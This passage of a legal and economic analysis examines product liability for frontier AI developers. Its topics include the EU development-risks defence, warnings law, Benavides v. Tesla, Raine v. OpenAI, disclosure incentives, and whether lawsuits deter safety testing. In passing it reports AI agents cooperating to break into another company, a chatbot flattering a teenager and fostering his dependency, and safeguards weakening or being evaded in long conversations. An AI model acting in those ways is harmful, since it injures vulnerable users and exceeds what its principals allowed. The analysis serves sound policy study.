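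How much the European defence weakens this incentive depends on whether a study needs new science. If the developer could find the flaw with existing methods, the flaw "could be discovered" and the defence fails, so the developer has reason to look. If finding it would first require new science, such as a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings, the defence protects a developer that never funded that research. The disagreement is therefore mainly about research that extends what can be discovered.

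Dropping the defence would still leave some worthwhile research undone, because a new way of finding flaws helps every developer, including those that paid nothing for it. If a method costs $10 million and saves four companies $4 million each, it is worth $16 million to them together, but none of them would fund it alone. They could share the cost, or a government could pay for it.

Supporters of the defence also overlook that a firm can limit the harm from dangers it cannot imagine by exposing fewer people to them at first. A developer liable for undiscoverable harms has a reason to start with a small group of users, even if it has no idea what might go wrong. This makes the case against the defence stronger for frontier models than for most products, since their developers can easily vary the number of users and openly say they expect surprises. It does not answer the objection about insurance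 or solve the problem of developers that could not pay for a catastrophe.

### Documented failures and new instances

Everyone in the AI field knows that chatbots invent facts, that some encourage users' delusions and that users find ways around safeguards, but nobody can list in advance every invented fact or every prompt that will get past a filter. If a developer argues that a particular failure was undiscoverable, a court will have to decide how precisely anyone needed to know about it for the defence to fail.

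The blood case favours the victim, because an unsafe answer from a model with a known tendency to give such answers resembles an infected bag from a supply known to contain some. On Burton's reasoning, the developer supplied the model at its own risk. The analogy is imperfect because most bags were clean, so a court could compare the infected one with the rest, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaw. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), that AI products exhibit "behavior" where traditional products have static conditions, and that this frustrates the usual test of defectiveness. Such behaviour also complicates the defence, because it is unclear whether the developer must have been able to discover the tendency, its cause, or the conversation that did the harm.

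A court cannot treat every general warning as knowledge of a risk. Developers often say that models may behave unexpectedly, so the defence would never apply to AI if that were enough. A workable test would be whether the documented failure was specific enough for someone to look for it. "This model may encourage delusions in long conversations" would pass, because a tester can simulate long conversations with deluded users, but "Advanced AI may surprise us" would be too vague. Under this test, a developer could once have plausibly argued that nobody could foresee large numbers of AI agents cooperating to break into another company. That argument has become much harder for any developer to make since OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026.

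### Unpublished findings

Developers discover many flaws that they do not publish, and whether such a finding counts against the defence depends on who is being sued. In the blood case, Burton suggested that research kept inside one company's laboratory might be as inaccessible as the Manchurian journal. A developer could therefore say that it had no access to a rival's secret results. The victim has a good answer if the rival used ordinary methods, because the rival's success is evidence that others could have found the same flaw in their own models. That answer is much weaker if the rival used a secret technique.

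Taken literally, an objective test that ignores what the producer actually knew might let the developer that made the finding plead that the rest of the world was ignorant. The wording of the directive offers a way to avoid this absurd result, because the developer must prove that the defect could not be discovered, and it had discovered it. A confidential report from an outside tester should have the same effect, since the developer had read it. Victims would need to obtain these documents, and the fear that they might is one reason a company could prefer not to look for defects. This problem arises under every rule that depends on knowledge.

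It is becoming harder for developers to argue that published findings were inaccessible. In Tesauro's example, distance and language put a finding out of reach, but a developer of frontier models owns software that can search and translate research from around the world in minutes. When a developer such as Anthropic reports a new kind of failure in a system card, courts will expect its competitors to know about it, which weakens the defence for any whose models fail in the same way.

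### What a first stage reveals

If the first stage of a release reveals a flaw and the developer widens the release without fixing it, the developer cannot use the defence against anyone the flaw injures afterwards. Under the directive, the developer of a hosted model also loses the defence if knowledge from elsewhere makes the flaw discoverable after launch, because a manufacturer keeps control of a product as long as it can supply updates. If a model launches in January, researchers publish a way to detect its flaw in June, and the flaw injures a user in September, the developer cannot rely on what people knew in January.

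An injury in March is a harder case. Judges will probably consider knowledge up to the time of the injury. The victim might argue that the flaw became discoverable while the developer was still in control. This is literally true, but reading the defence this way would practically abolish it for hosted products, because somebody has discovered the flaw by the time of any trial.

The rule is hard to apply to open weights. Under the definition's wording, the developer may still be in control because it can post a corrected version, even though it cannot make anyone install it. If courts decide that control ended with the download, only knowledge on the day of release counts. A developer that released open weights would then have an easier defence than one that kept the power to correct its model.

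Courts will also have to decide whether a developer that skipped the first stage can use the defence at all. The victim could argue that a limited release is a known way of finding flaws, and in the running example it finds this one 80 per cent of the time. If the court agrees, a developer that released immediately has no defence and faces $200 million of expected damages. A developer that staged the release and found nothing could point to its failed search as evidence that the flaw was undiscoverable. If that always worked, staging would cost it only the $60 million delay, and the defence would strongly encourage staging. If the court rejects the victim's argument, both developers have the defence, immediate release costs nothing, and liability gives developers no incentive to stage.

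The developer's argument has some force, because the directive refers to scientific and technical knowledge, and a fact that can be learned only by exposing the public to a product is arguably not yet part of that knowledge. Otherwise a drug company could never use the defence for a rare side effect, since wider use would always have revealed it. The victim's argument is stronger where the missing stage was a structured test with vetted partners, which is closer to ordinary testing than to an experiment on the public. In Massachusetts, a plaintiff could similarly argue that such a stage was "reasonable testing".

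### National choices and the British review

EU countries can still exclude the defence, within limits. A country that already excludes it may continue to do so if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for writing the directive into national law. Any new exclusion must cover only specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate, and the country must notify the Commission and wait up to six months before adopting it. A country that currently allows the defence therefore cannot abolish it for all products, but it could propose to abolish it for frontier models.

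None of the national plans described in Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) does that. As of late June, Finland's draft left out the defence, as its old law did. Hungary's new law included the defence but limited its use for pharmaceuticals. Germany's draft kept it except for genetically engineered products. The Czech, Danish, Dutch and Swedish drafts also kept it. Faegre Drinker listed 13 countries, including France, Spain, Belgium and Luxembourg, as having made no significant progress, although Jones Day had found published drafts in two of the 13, Poland and Lithuania.

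The differences between member states will matter a great deal to some victims. If the same undiscoverable flaw injures one user in Helsinki and another in Berlin, the user in Helsinki can recover damages but the user in Berlin may not be able to. The differences will matter much less to developers deciding how to release a model, because Finland has little more than 1 per cent of the EU's population.

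Great Britain still has the 1987 Act, while Northern Ireland is due to follow the new directive under its post-Brexit arrangements. The Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025), the terms of reference for a review of the Act, suggested that rules tied to knowledge at the time of supply may need amending for software and other products that their makers keep updating after sale. The review's consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out the provisional proposals, which would treat AI systems as products and keep the existing defences, updated to work for digital products. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them. The government has separately promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Commission's review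 (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*).

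## Warnings and the honest disclosure of capabilities

The development-risks defence covers only dangers that nobody could have discovered. A developer that knows or should know of a danger has to decide whom to tell and how plainly. Victims who think it disclosed too little can sue for failure to warn. Drug companies have long faced such claims, and in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash, a court recently applied the same rules to software that Tesla was accused of overselling.

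### When a warning is due

Shortly before the Tesla trial, Judge Beth Bloom summarised Florida's rules on warnings in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). A maker must warn of its product's dangerous propensities, even those that appear only when someone uses the product in an unintended way. It need not warn of a danger that would be obvious to a reasonable person or that the particular user already understood. Most people probably realise by now that chatbots make mistakes, but few would guess that a chatbot's safeguards can weaken after hundreds of messages, so a developer that knows this has reason to warn users.

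An adequate warning makes the possible harm apparent and is forceful enough that a reasonable person would take care in proportion to the danger. An instruction alone does not qualify. Tesla's dashboard displayed instructions to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom refused to treat these as adequate warnings. An instruction under a chat window to check important information has the same weakness.

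The placement of a warning also matters. Florida courts consider how dangerous the product is, how people use it, how forceful the warning is, what burden a warning would impose, and how likely the warning is to reach the people who need it. Someone who never read a warning normally cannot challenge its wording, but may still argue that the maker put it where people would miss it.

### Proving that a warning would have helped

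The victim must also show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury, which is hard to prove because none was given. Many courts therefore presume that the victim would have heeded one. They derived this "heeding presumption" from a passage in the 1965 *Restatement* that let a seller that gave a warning assume people would follow it, and they applied the same assumption in the victim's favor when the seller gave no proper warning. The seller can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the user had ignored similar warnings before.

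California law is less favorable to plaintiffs. In *Huitt v. Southern California Gas Co.* (2010), a state appeals court declined to apply the presumption, so parents suing OpenAI in San Francisco may have to persuade a jury that they would have acted on a warning. A parent can testify that she would have taken the app off her son's phone, but jurors may wonder how much grief and hindsight have shaped her answer.

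A maker can sometimes satisfy its duty to warn by warning an expert intermediary instead of the person at risk. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug generally has to warn the doctor and not the patient, because the doctor knows the patient's history and chooses the treatment. Courts have made exceptions for some mass vaccinations, where no doctor makes an individual decision, and New Jersey's Supreme Court made one in 1999 for drugs advertised directly to consumers. The patient must still prove that a better warning would have made a difference. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that she can do this, even if her doctor would have recommended the treatment anyway, by showing that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused.

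A similar rule applies outside medicine. *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a California asbestos case, lets a supplier rely on its customer to warn people further down the supply chain, but only if that reliance is reasonable. The supplier must also have warned the customer, or have sold to a sophisticated buyer that knew or should have known of the danger.

### Safer designs

A 16-inch tyre exploded and badly injured Roberto Martinez, a Texas mechanic, when he tried to fit it onto a 16.5-inch wheel. A label on the tyre warned against doing this. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court upheld an award against the manufacturer because a stronger edge, which rivals already used, could have prevented the explosion. The court followed the 1998 *Restatement*, under which a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product should do so, rather than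 just warn of it and leave a significant risk. People forget warnings or read them in a hurry, and a safer design protects them anyway.

Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads. But the car let drivers activate Autopilot on two-lane county roads, including the one where the crash happened. A developer has the same problem if its terms forbid a use that its software could easily block. For example, a warning that a chatbot is unsuitable for people in crisis is a poor answer to a design claim if the developer could have trained the chatbot to recognise a crisis and respond safely. The recitals of the EU's 2024 directive reflect the same view, and also state that a producer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

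The principle has a limit. If a model must be able to discuss toxic compounds to help a chemist, removing that ability may do more harm than good, and warnings and restricted access are then the realistic precautions.

### The power to change a label

In 2000 Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and received Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by direct injection. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons had to amputate her forearm. The label warned of this risk but did not tell clinicians to use a safer drip instead. A jury awarded her $7.4 million. Wyeth argued that federal law preempted (overrode) her claim because the FDA had approved the label.

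The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). FDA rules allowed a company to strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal law and Vermont's. The record contained at least 20 earlier cases in which injecting the drug had led to amputation. As Sharkey notes, makers of brand-name drugs also have a federal duty to revise a label as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking the drug to a serious hazard. Justice Alito objected in dissent that the FDA weighs a drug's effects on all patients, while a jury sees only the injured one.

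Two years later, the Court reached the opposite result in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken generic versions of a stomach drug, metoclopramide, for years and developed a severe movement disorder. Federal law required a generic drug's label to match the brand's, so the generic makers could not strengthen the warnings on their own. The Court held 5–4 that federal law barred the women's claims. It admitted that this made little sense from their point of view, since they could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name drug.

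*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) then clarified what a brand-name drug company must show to argue that the FDA would have refused a stronger warning. The company must have given the FDA all the information that justified the warning, and the FDA must have told the company that it would not approve the warning. A company that withholds such information from the FDA therefore loses this defence, which sensibly rewards candour.

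Frontier developers are much closer to Wyeth's position than PLIVA's. No American agency approves the text of a system card, and a developer can revise it quickly. A law that fixed the exact wording could give developers PLIVA's defence. If the law only set a minimum, developers could still add warnings and would probably be liable if they disclosed too little.

Open weights complicate the duty to warn, because a company that hosts another developer's model may know only what that developer published. The host can still write its own warnings, so it can't argue, as PLIVA did, that federal law barred it from changing them. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), the California Supreme Court let children injured by a generic drug sue the brand-name company, because that company controlled the label the generic maker had to copy. Most states reject that rule. Even in California, it would apply to AI only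 partly, because hosts don't have to copy the original developer's model card.

### What Merck knew about Vioxx

The Vioxx case is a test of whether the threat of lawsuits makes a company disclose risks early. Merck launched the painkiller in 1999. In a trial it published in 2000, 0.4 per cent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on an older drug, naproxen. Merck said that naproxen protected the heart. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group, but lawsuits later uncovered a March 2000 e-mail in which Merck's head of research wrote that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there". The published paper also left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients, which the researchers said had occurred after the cut-off date for the analysis.

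The FDA told Merck in 2001 that its promotion of Vioxx played down findings of heart risk. The label did not report them until April 2002. In September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial showed that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke, and Merck withdrew the drug. A Texas jury awarded one widow $253 million in 2005, but an appeals court threw out the award because she had not proved that Vioxx caused her husband's death. Merck won most of the trials that followed, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the remaining claims.

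American product law was as strict with drug companies in 2000 as in 2005, yet the prospect of liability did not lead Merck to warn promptly about Vioxx. One reason may be that Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion a year, so the settlement cost Merck less than two years of the drug's sales. Another may be that an ambiguous result lets a company believe the more comfortable explanation. An AI developer that sees a model misbehave in a test can likewise tell itself that the test was unrealistic. But the lawsuits revealed what Merck's scientists had written to one another, and other companies could learn from that.

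### Longer labels

Liability can also lead companies to list every possible risk. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products*, a 1988 case about gas cylinders, Judge Stephen Williams wrote that each extra item on a label "dilutes the punch of every other item". In 2006 the FDA added a short summary to the labels of newer drugs because doctors could not easily find what mattered. When Jon Duke, Jeff Friedlin and Patrick Ryan counted the side effects on about 5,600 American drug labels in 2011, they still found an average of 70 per label and a maximum of 525.

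These figures don't establish that lawsuits made labels long, since companies also list side effects because regulators ask for them and because trials record every complaint. *PLIVA* offers a rough comparison because it largely freed generic makers from suits over their warnings. In 2013 the consumer group Public Citizen counted 53 drugs that had received a "black box", the FDA's most serious kind of warning, after generic versions were on sale. Important dangers can therefore emerge when the companies selling much of the supply have little legal reason to look for them. Also in 2013, the FDA proposed letting generic makers update their own labels, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

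Lawsuits probably have both effects. They punish a company for omitting a danger far more often than for burying one under 69 others, so cautious lawyers add more warnings. For AI, the equivalent is a model card that lists every imaginable risk without indicating which ones the developer has seen.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 miles per hour when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but did not alert him or brake. It ran through the junction and hit the parked vehicle, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. She died and he was seriously hurt.

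Tesla argued that everyone knows the danger of driving without looking at the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was that of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she held that a jury could find that not everyone knew it. The name suggested more ability than the system had, and Tesla's own surveys showed that many consumers thought it meant the car could drive itself. Elon Musk, the chief executive, had called the system safer than human drivers, and a Tesla commercial had said that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". It did not matter that McGee might never have seen any of this, because obviousness depends on what an average consumer would think.

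The evidence also included a safety report on Tesla's website, which purported to show that cars using Autopilot crashed far less often than others. Tesla published these figures voluntarily, much as AI developers do in parts of a system card, and they helped the plaintiffs show that the danger was not obvious. The manual contained several pages of warnings that Bloom thought appeared accurate and clear. McGee had not read them, but an expert said they were hard to reach on the touchscreen, so the warning claim went to the jury along with the design claim.

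Tesla had a serious defence. McGee admitted that he knew it was his job to watch the road, and the plaintiffs' expert accepted that drivers without Autopilot also ran that stop sign. But McGee had thought of the system as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car, and he did not know how badly the software might fail.

Bloom dismissed the victims' claim for negligent misrepresentation because Tesla had said nothing to them and they had not relied on anything it said. Exaggeration therefore helped these bystanders only by strengthening their warning claim. A customer who relied on the exaggeration can sue over it more directly. After a driver died when his Tesla hit a fire engine in California in 2023, a judge allowed claims of fraudulent misrepresentation over the Autopilot name and Musk's statements to proceed. Tesla settled that case in September 2026, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*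 (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

In August 2025 the *Benavides* jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, after rejecting a $60 million settlement offer. Tesla complained afterwards that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury. The complaint had some basis, since the court had rebuked the plaintiffs for taking some of those statements out of context, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Judge Bloom still upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

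Tesla has appealed. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, the Chamber and NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, ask the appeals court to reverse. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to void the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Even with that limit, about $129 million, Tesla would owe far more than the settlement it refused.

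The jury did not say how much weight it gave to the advertising and how much to the design, but the case should still worry a frontier developer's lawyers. Tesla was careful in its manual but not in its slogans, which reach far more people. A developer is in a similar position if it describes a model's weaknesses on page 140 of a system card but calls the model a trusted adviser in its advertisements.

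### System cards as warnings

For consumers, a system card is a worse warning than Tesla's manual, which was at least inside the car. A system card is usually a long technical document on a separate web page, and a teenager who opens a chatbot has no reason to look for it. Under the Florida factors, it is very unlikely to reach the people who need it. It also describes test results more than consequences. A user who reads that a model scored 94 per cent on a self-harm benchmark still does not know what might happen to him or what he should do about it. A short message in the chat window when the danger arises would serve him better.

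A consumer who reads and understands the card may have a weaker claim, because Florida law requires no warning about a danger the user already knows. This helps the developer only against the few people who read the card.

Businesses that build on a model are a more natural audience. If the model card says that safeguards weaken in long conversations, an engineer can limit session length or check messages with separate software. If a hospital buys a model for its radiologists and the card explains which scans the model misreads, the developer can plausibly rely on the hospital, much as a drug company relies on a doctor. The developer has less reason to rely on a two-person start-up that sells an AI companion to lonely teenagers. Under *Webb*, that reliance must be reasonable, so a developer that can see what its customers are building may have to do more than publish a model card.

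In the turbine case that Sharkey cites, the Supreme Court reasoned that the maker of the main product can often warn about the combined product better than the maker of an added part. With AI, the developer knows how the model behaves under stress, while the app company knows, for example, that its users are fourteen. A good warning needs both facts, and a card that only the developer writes will contain only the first.

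Bystanders do not read a product's warnings, but Florida courts let them sue by arguing that a warning would have changed what the user did, as Benavides's family and Angulo argued about McGee. The argument works when the user is careless or misinformed, but not when he is malicious, because learning that the model could help him will not deter a man planning an attack. In a suit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A duty to alert the police or an intended victim would be a different kind of duty, and would depend on what the developer noticed while the model was in use.

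### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the law-firm article *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*, they allege that the company failed to warn teenagers and parents about psychological dependency and harmful answers. They bring both the failure-to-warn claims and their design claims in strict liability and in negligence.

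The family's *First Amended Complaint* says that ChatGPT's design encouraged dependency by remembering personal details by default, imitating human empathy and flattering users. By the end, Adam and the chatbot were exchanging more than 650 messages a day. The family proposes a safer design that OpenAI already used for other requests. When a user asked for the text of a copyrighted book, ChatGPT would refuse and stop there. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines also required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. New guidelines, issued five days before GPT-4o's launch, required it to offer support and crisis resources but said it "should not change or quit the conversation". OpenAI could reply that a flat refusal may abandon someone who needs help, so a jury would have to decide which design was safer.

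The complaint also cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published four months after Adam's death, as evidence against the company. The card included results for GPT-4o, which handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100 per cent of the time on single prompts but scored 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns. The family infers that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before launch, and so had produced "the illusion of perfect safety scores". On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

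The lower score suggests that anyone who tested longer conversations could have found the weakness. It is also a problem for OpenAI's defence, because the company's answer relied on the model's mental-health testing and published safety scorecard, and a perfect score on isolated questions is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a boy who sent hundreds of messages a day. The lower score does not prove what OpenAI knew in May 2024, and it is not the failure rate for ordinary users, since test sets often concentrate on difficult cases.

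In that answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had reported suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, and that it did not cause his death (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also said he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards. These points bear mostly on causation and design. Telling a user to call a crisis line does not warn him that the chatbot may deepen his dependency or that its safeguards weaken, and Adam's parents did not see the messages. If a jury accepts that they would have stepped in after a proper warning, the referrals do little to rebut the failure-to-warn claim.

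No jury is close to deciding this. *Raine* is one of several suits against OpenAI that a San Francisco court is handling together. The judge who coordinated them in February 2026 paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

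### Voluntary and mandatory disclosure

When buyers know that a company has test results, competition may push it to disclose them without any law. Buyers can treat silence as a bad sign, so the company with the best results publishes them, the next best does so to avoid looking worse, and eventually only the worst stays silent. This argument fails if buyers cannot tell whether a silent company has bad results or none at all.

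Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, studied this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). To illustrate their main point, suppose an AI assistant is worth $100 a year to each customer, before counting any harm it does. It is equally likely to be a safe model that causes $10 of expected harm or a flawed one that causes $50, and the developer pays no damages. Customers who can't tell which kind it is will pay $70, those who know it is safe will pay $90, and those who know it is flawed will pay $50. The developer could find out which kind it has by doing a study.

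| Rule | Price after a good result | Price after a bad result | Average price with a study | Price without a study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must disclose results | $90 | $50 | $70 | $70 |
| Developer may stay silent | $90 | $70 | $80 | $70 |

If the developer must publish whatever it finds, it gains nothing on average from a study, so it does not run one. If it may stay silent, it publishes good news and hides bad news, and the study is worth up to $10 per customer. The table assumes that customers are not suspicious of silence. If they are, the price of a silent developer's model falls, giving developers even more reason to look for a good result to publish. Mandatory disclosure therefore reveals more of what studies find but leads developers to run fewer of them than voluntary disclosure does. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better for society, and that the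 same holds under negligence.

Strict liability changes the result if the developer compensates every injured customer in full. Customers will then pay $100 whether or not the model is safe, so the developer gains nothing by hiding the risk, and the two disclosure rules become equivalent. This is a strong argument for strict liability, but it depends on victims recovering all their losses. If they win compensation only one time in five, customers still bear most of the risk, and the developer can still profit by not disclosing it.

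The model also concerns people who buy the product. A customer has little reason to pay less for an assistant just because it could help someone attack a stranger's computer, so the market does not reward developers for disclosing that danger. Ramakrishnan expects the fear of tort suits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and he wants government or neutral experts to check that they investigate properly. A statute can require disclosure, but what a developer must disclose still depends on what it has looked for, and lawsuits may deter it from looking.

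### Telling attackers

Unlike a warning about a car's brakes, a warning about an AI model may be very useful to criminals. A report that a model can find a certain kind of software flaw shows defenders what to repair and attackers what to try. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined this trade-off in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Publication does less harm if attackers would soon have made the discovery anyway, and more good if defenders can act on it quickly. Software engineers are used to publishing flaws because a patch often follows. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this practice suits AI, because some of the harms have no equivalent of a patch.

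Whether disclosing a weakness does more good than harm often depends on how much detail the developer publishes. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that works on its own model and several rivals'. If it publishes the exact prompt, other developers can block it, which prevents $20 million of harm, but criminals first use it against the slowest of them and cause $30 million. If it instead sends the prompt privately to those developers and publishes only the kind of weakness involved, it can keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm. However, outsiders cannot check a claim whose details are secret, so they have to take more on trust. A developer could also use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

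Warning law can allow developers to withhold details that would help attackers. A warning is meant to let people protect themselves, so a court has no reason to require that it include a working attack. Florida courts weigh the burden of giving a warning, among other factors, and that burden could reasonably include the risk of helping criminals. Cases are harder when the people in danger need the same details as the attacker. A hospital that runs vulnerable software may be unable to fix it without knowing exactly which flaw a model can exploit. If the developer tells every hospital, the information will probably leak, but if it tells only the largest, patients elsewhere stay exposed.

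## Whether liability discourages testing and record-keeping

The argument that lawsuits discourage developers from looking for dangers, which Ramakrishnan applies to frontier AI, runs as follows:

1. Testing a model creates documents, such as logs, draft reports and e-mails in which staff argue about the results.
2. An injured person's lawyers can obtain these documents in discovery.
3. The documents help her prove that the model can cause the kind of harm she suffered, and that the developer was aware of it.
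4. A company that knew of a serious danger and carried on regardless may owe punitive damages as well as compensation.
5. A developer that cares only about money will therefore test less, or write less down.

The last step is doubtful if the developer can fix whatever it finds, because then nobody gets hurt and the documents don't harm the developer. It is more convincing for dangers that a developer can find but only partly fix, such as jailbreaks.

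Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that would cause $200 million of harm. A $1 million study would reveal the flaw, and a $15 million repair would then prevent three-quarters of the harm. If the developer skips the study, victims have a 20 per cent chance of winning compensation. If it runs the study, its records may raise that chance to 60 per cent and lead jurors to double the award with punitive damages. But a court may instead treat the study and repair as reasonable care, in which case the developer owes nothing.

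| Situation | Developer's expected cost | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| No study | $4m | $20m |
| Study and partial repair, jurors punish the developer for what it knew | $8.5m | $7.5m |
| Study and partial repair, court finds reasonable care | $2.5m | $7.5m |
| Study and complete repair | $2.5m | $2.5m |

The study with a partial repair is worth $12.5 million to society. Compared with not doing the study, it costs the developer $4.5 million more if jurors punish the developer, and saves the developer $1.5 million if the court is satisfied. Abolishing punitive damages would not change the developer's decision in the second row. The developer would still expect to pay $5.5 million, because the study helps victims win.

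### Toxic substances

Lawyers first made this argument about chemicals. A woman with leukaemia who sues the maker of a solvent has to prove that the solvent can cause leukaemia and that it caused hers. Proving the first usually requires studies of animals or exposed workers, which the manufacturer is in the best position to carry out. If nobody has done them, she loses. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wendy Wagner (1997) argued that manufacturers are therefore often better off not knowing the long-term effects of what they sell. Wagner (2004) added that when the stakes are high, companies will also spend money to discredit public research that points to harm.

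*Toxic Ignorance* (Environmental Defense Fund, 1997) reported that the most basic safety data were missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce. But tests cost money and the law seldom required them, so it is hard to tell how much liability discouraged companies from testing. Drug trials do not settle the question either, because regulators require them.

Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive to avoid testing is stronger for AI developers because no comparable regulator requires them to test. That is mostly right, although California's transparency act and the European code of practice now put some pressure on them.

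The chemical analogy is weak in one respect, because a victim's conversation with a chatbot normally survives and her family can read it without commissioning a study. The analogy fits better when the question is whether long conversations with a chatbot can make a vulnerable person psychotic, because answering that requires data on very many users, which the developer has. Even so, in October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI published an unflattering estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

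### How the choice of rule affects the problem

Under negligence, a developer's records can be used against it to show which dangers it knew about and which precautions it turned down. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would only partly solve this problem. Victims could recover compensation without such evidence, but evidence of blame would still allow punitive damages, and jurors tend to award more for pain and suffering when they think a company behaved badly.

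He also argues that evidence of causation increases a developer's expected liability more under strict liability. Suppose a study would give a victim with $10 million of losses proof that the model harmed her. If she must also prove carelessness and has an even chance of doing so, the study adds $5 million to the developer's expected liability. Under strict liability she doesn't have to prove carelessness, so the study adds the full $10 million.

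Ramakrishnan's analysis seems to contradict Shavell's, in which strict liability without a development-risks defence gave a developer good reason to study its model. But Shavell assumed that victims could recover damages whether or not the study existed. His analysis suits a case like an AI agent wiping a hospital's files in front of its staff, while Ramakrishnan's suits a fraud that nobody can trace to a particular model.

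Lawsuits also uncover information, and negligence claims may uncover more than strict liability claims. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness must investigate how the company made its decisions, while one who doesn't can avoid that expense. Ramakrishnan accepts this point but does not think it justifies making an injured person's case harder. He notes that families suing OpenAI have investigated its conduct anyway, since evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase an award.

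### The Ford Pinto

Companies fear their own risk analyses partly because of the story of the Ford Pinto, a small car introduced in 1970 with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. In the popular version, Ford calculated in a memo that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than fitting an $11 part, and jurors punished the company when they saw the memo.

Two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, wrote the memo in 1973 for federal regulators who were considering a rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over. It covered the 12.5 million cars and light trucks that all manufacturers sold in a year. At $11 per vehicle, complying with the rule would have cost about $137 million. Grush and Saunby estimated that it would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. They valued these benefits at $49.5 million, using the regulators' figure of $200,000 per death. The memo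 did not discuss the Pinto's tank, collisions from behind or what Ford might have to pay in court.

The law professor Gary Schwartz explained this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He also pointed out that the jury in the best-known Pinto trial, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, never saw the memo, because the judge had excluded it. The case arose from a 1972 crash in which a Pinto stalled on a Californian motorway and another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned.

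The jurors did see Ford's crash tests, in which Pintos leaked fuel after collisions at about 20 miles an hour but test cars with a rubber liner in the tank did not. They also heard that changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected the tank at well over 30 miles an hour. A former Ford executive testified that senior managers knew of the weakness when they approved the car. In 1978 the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

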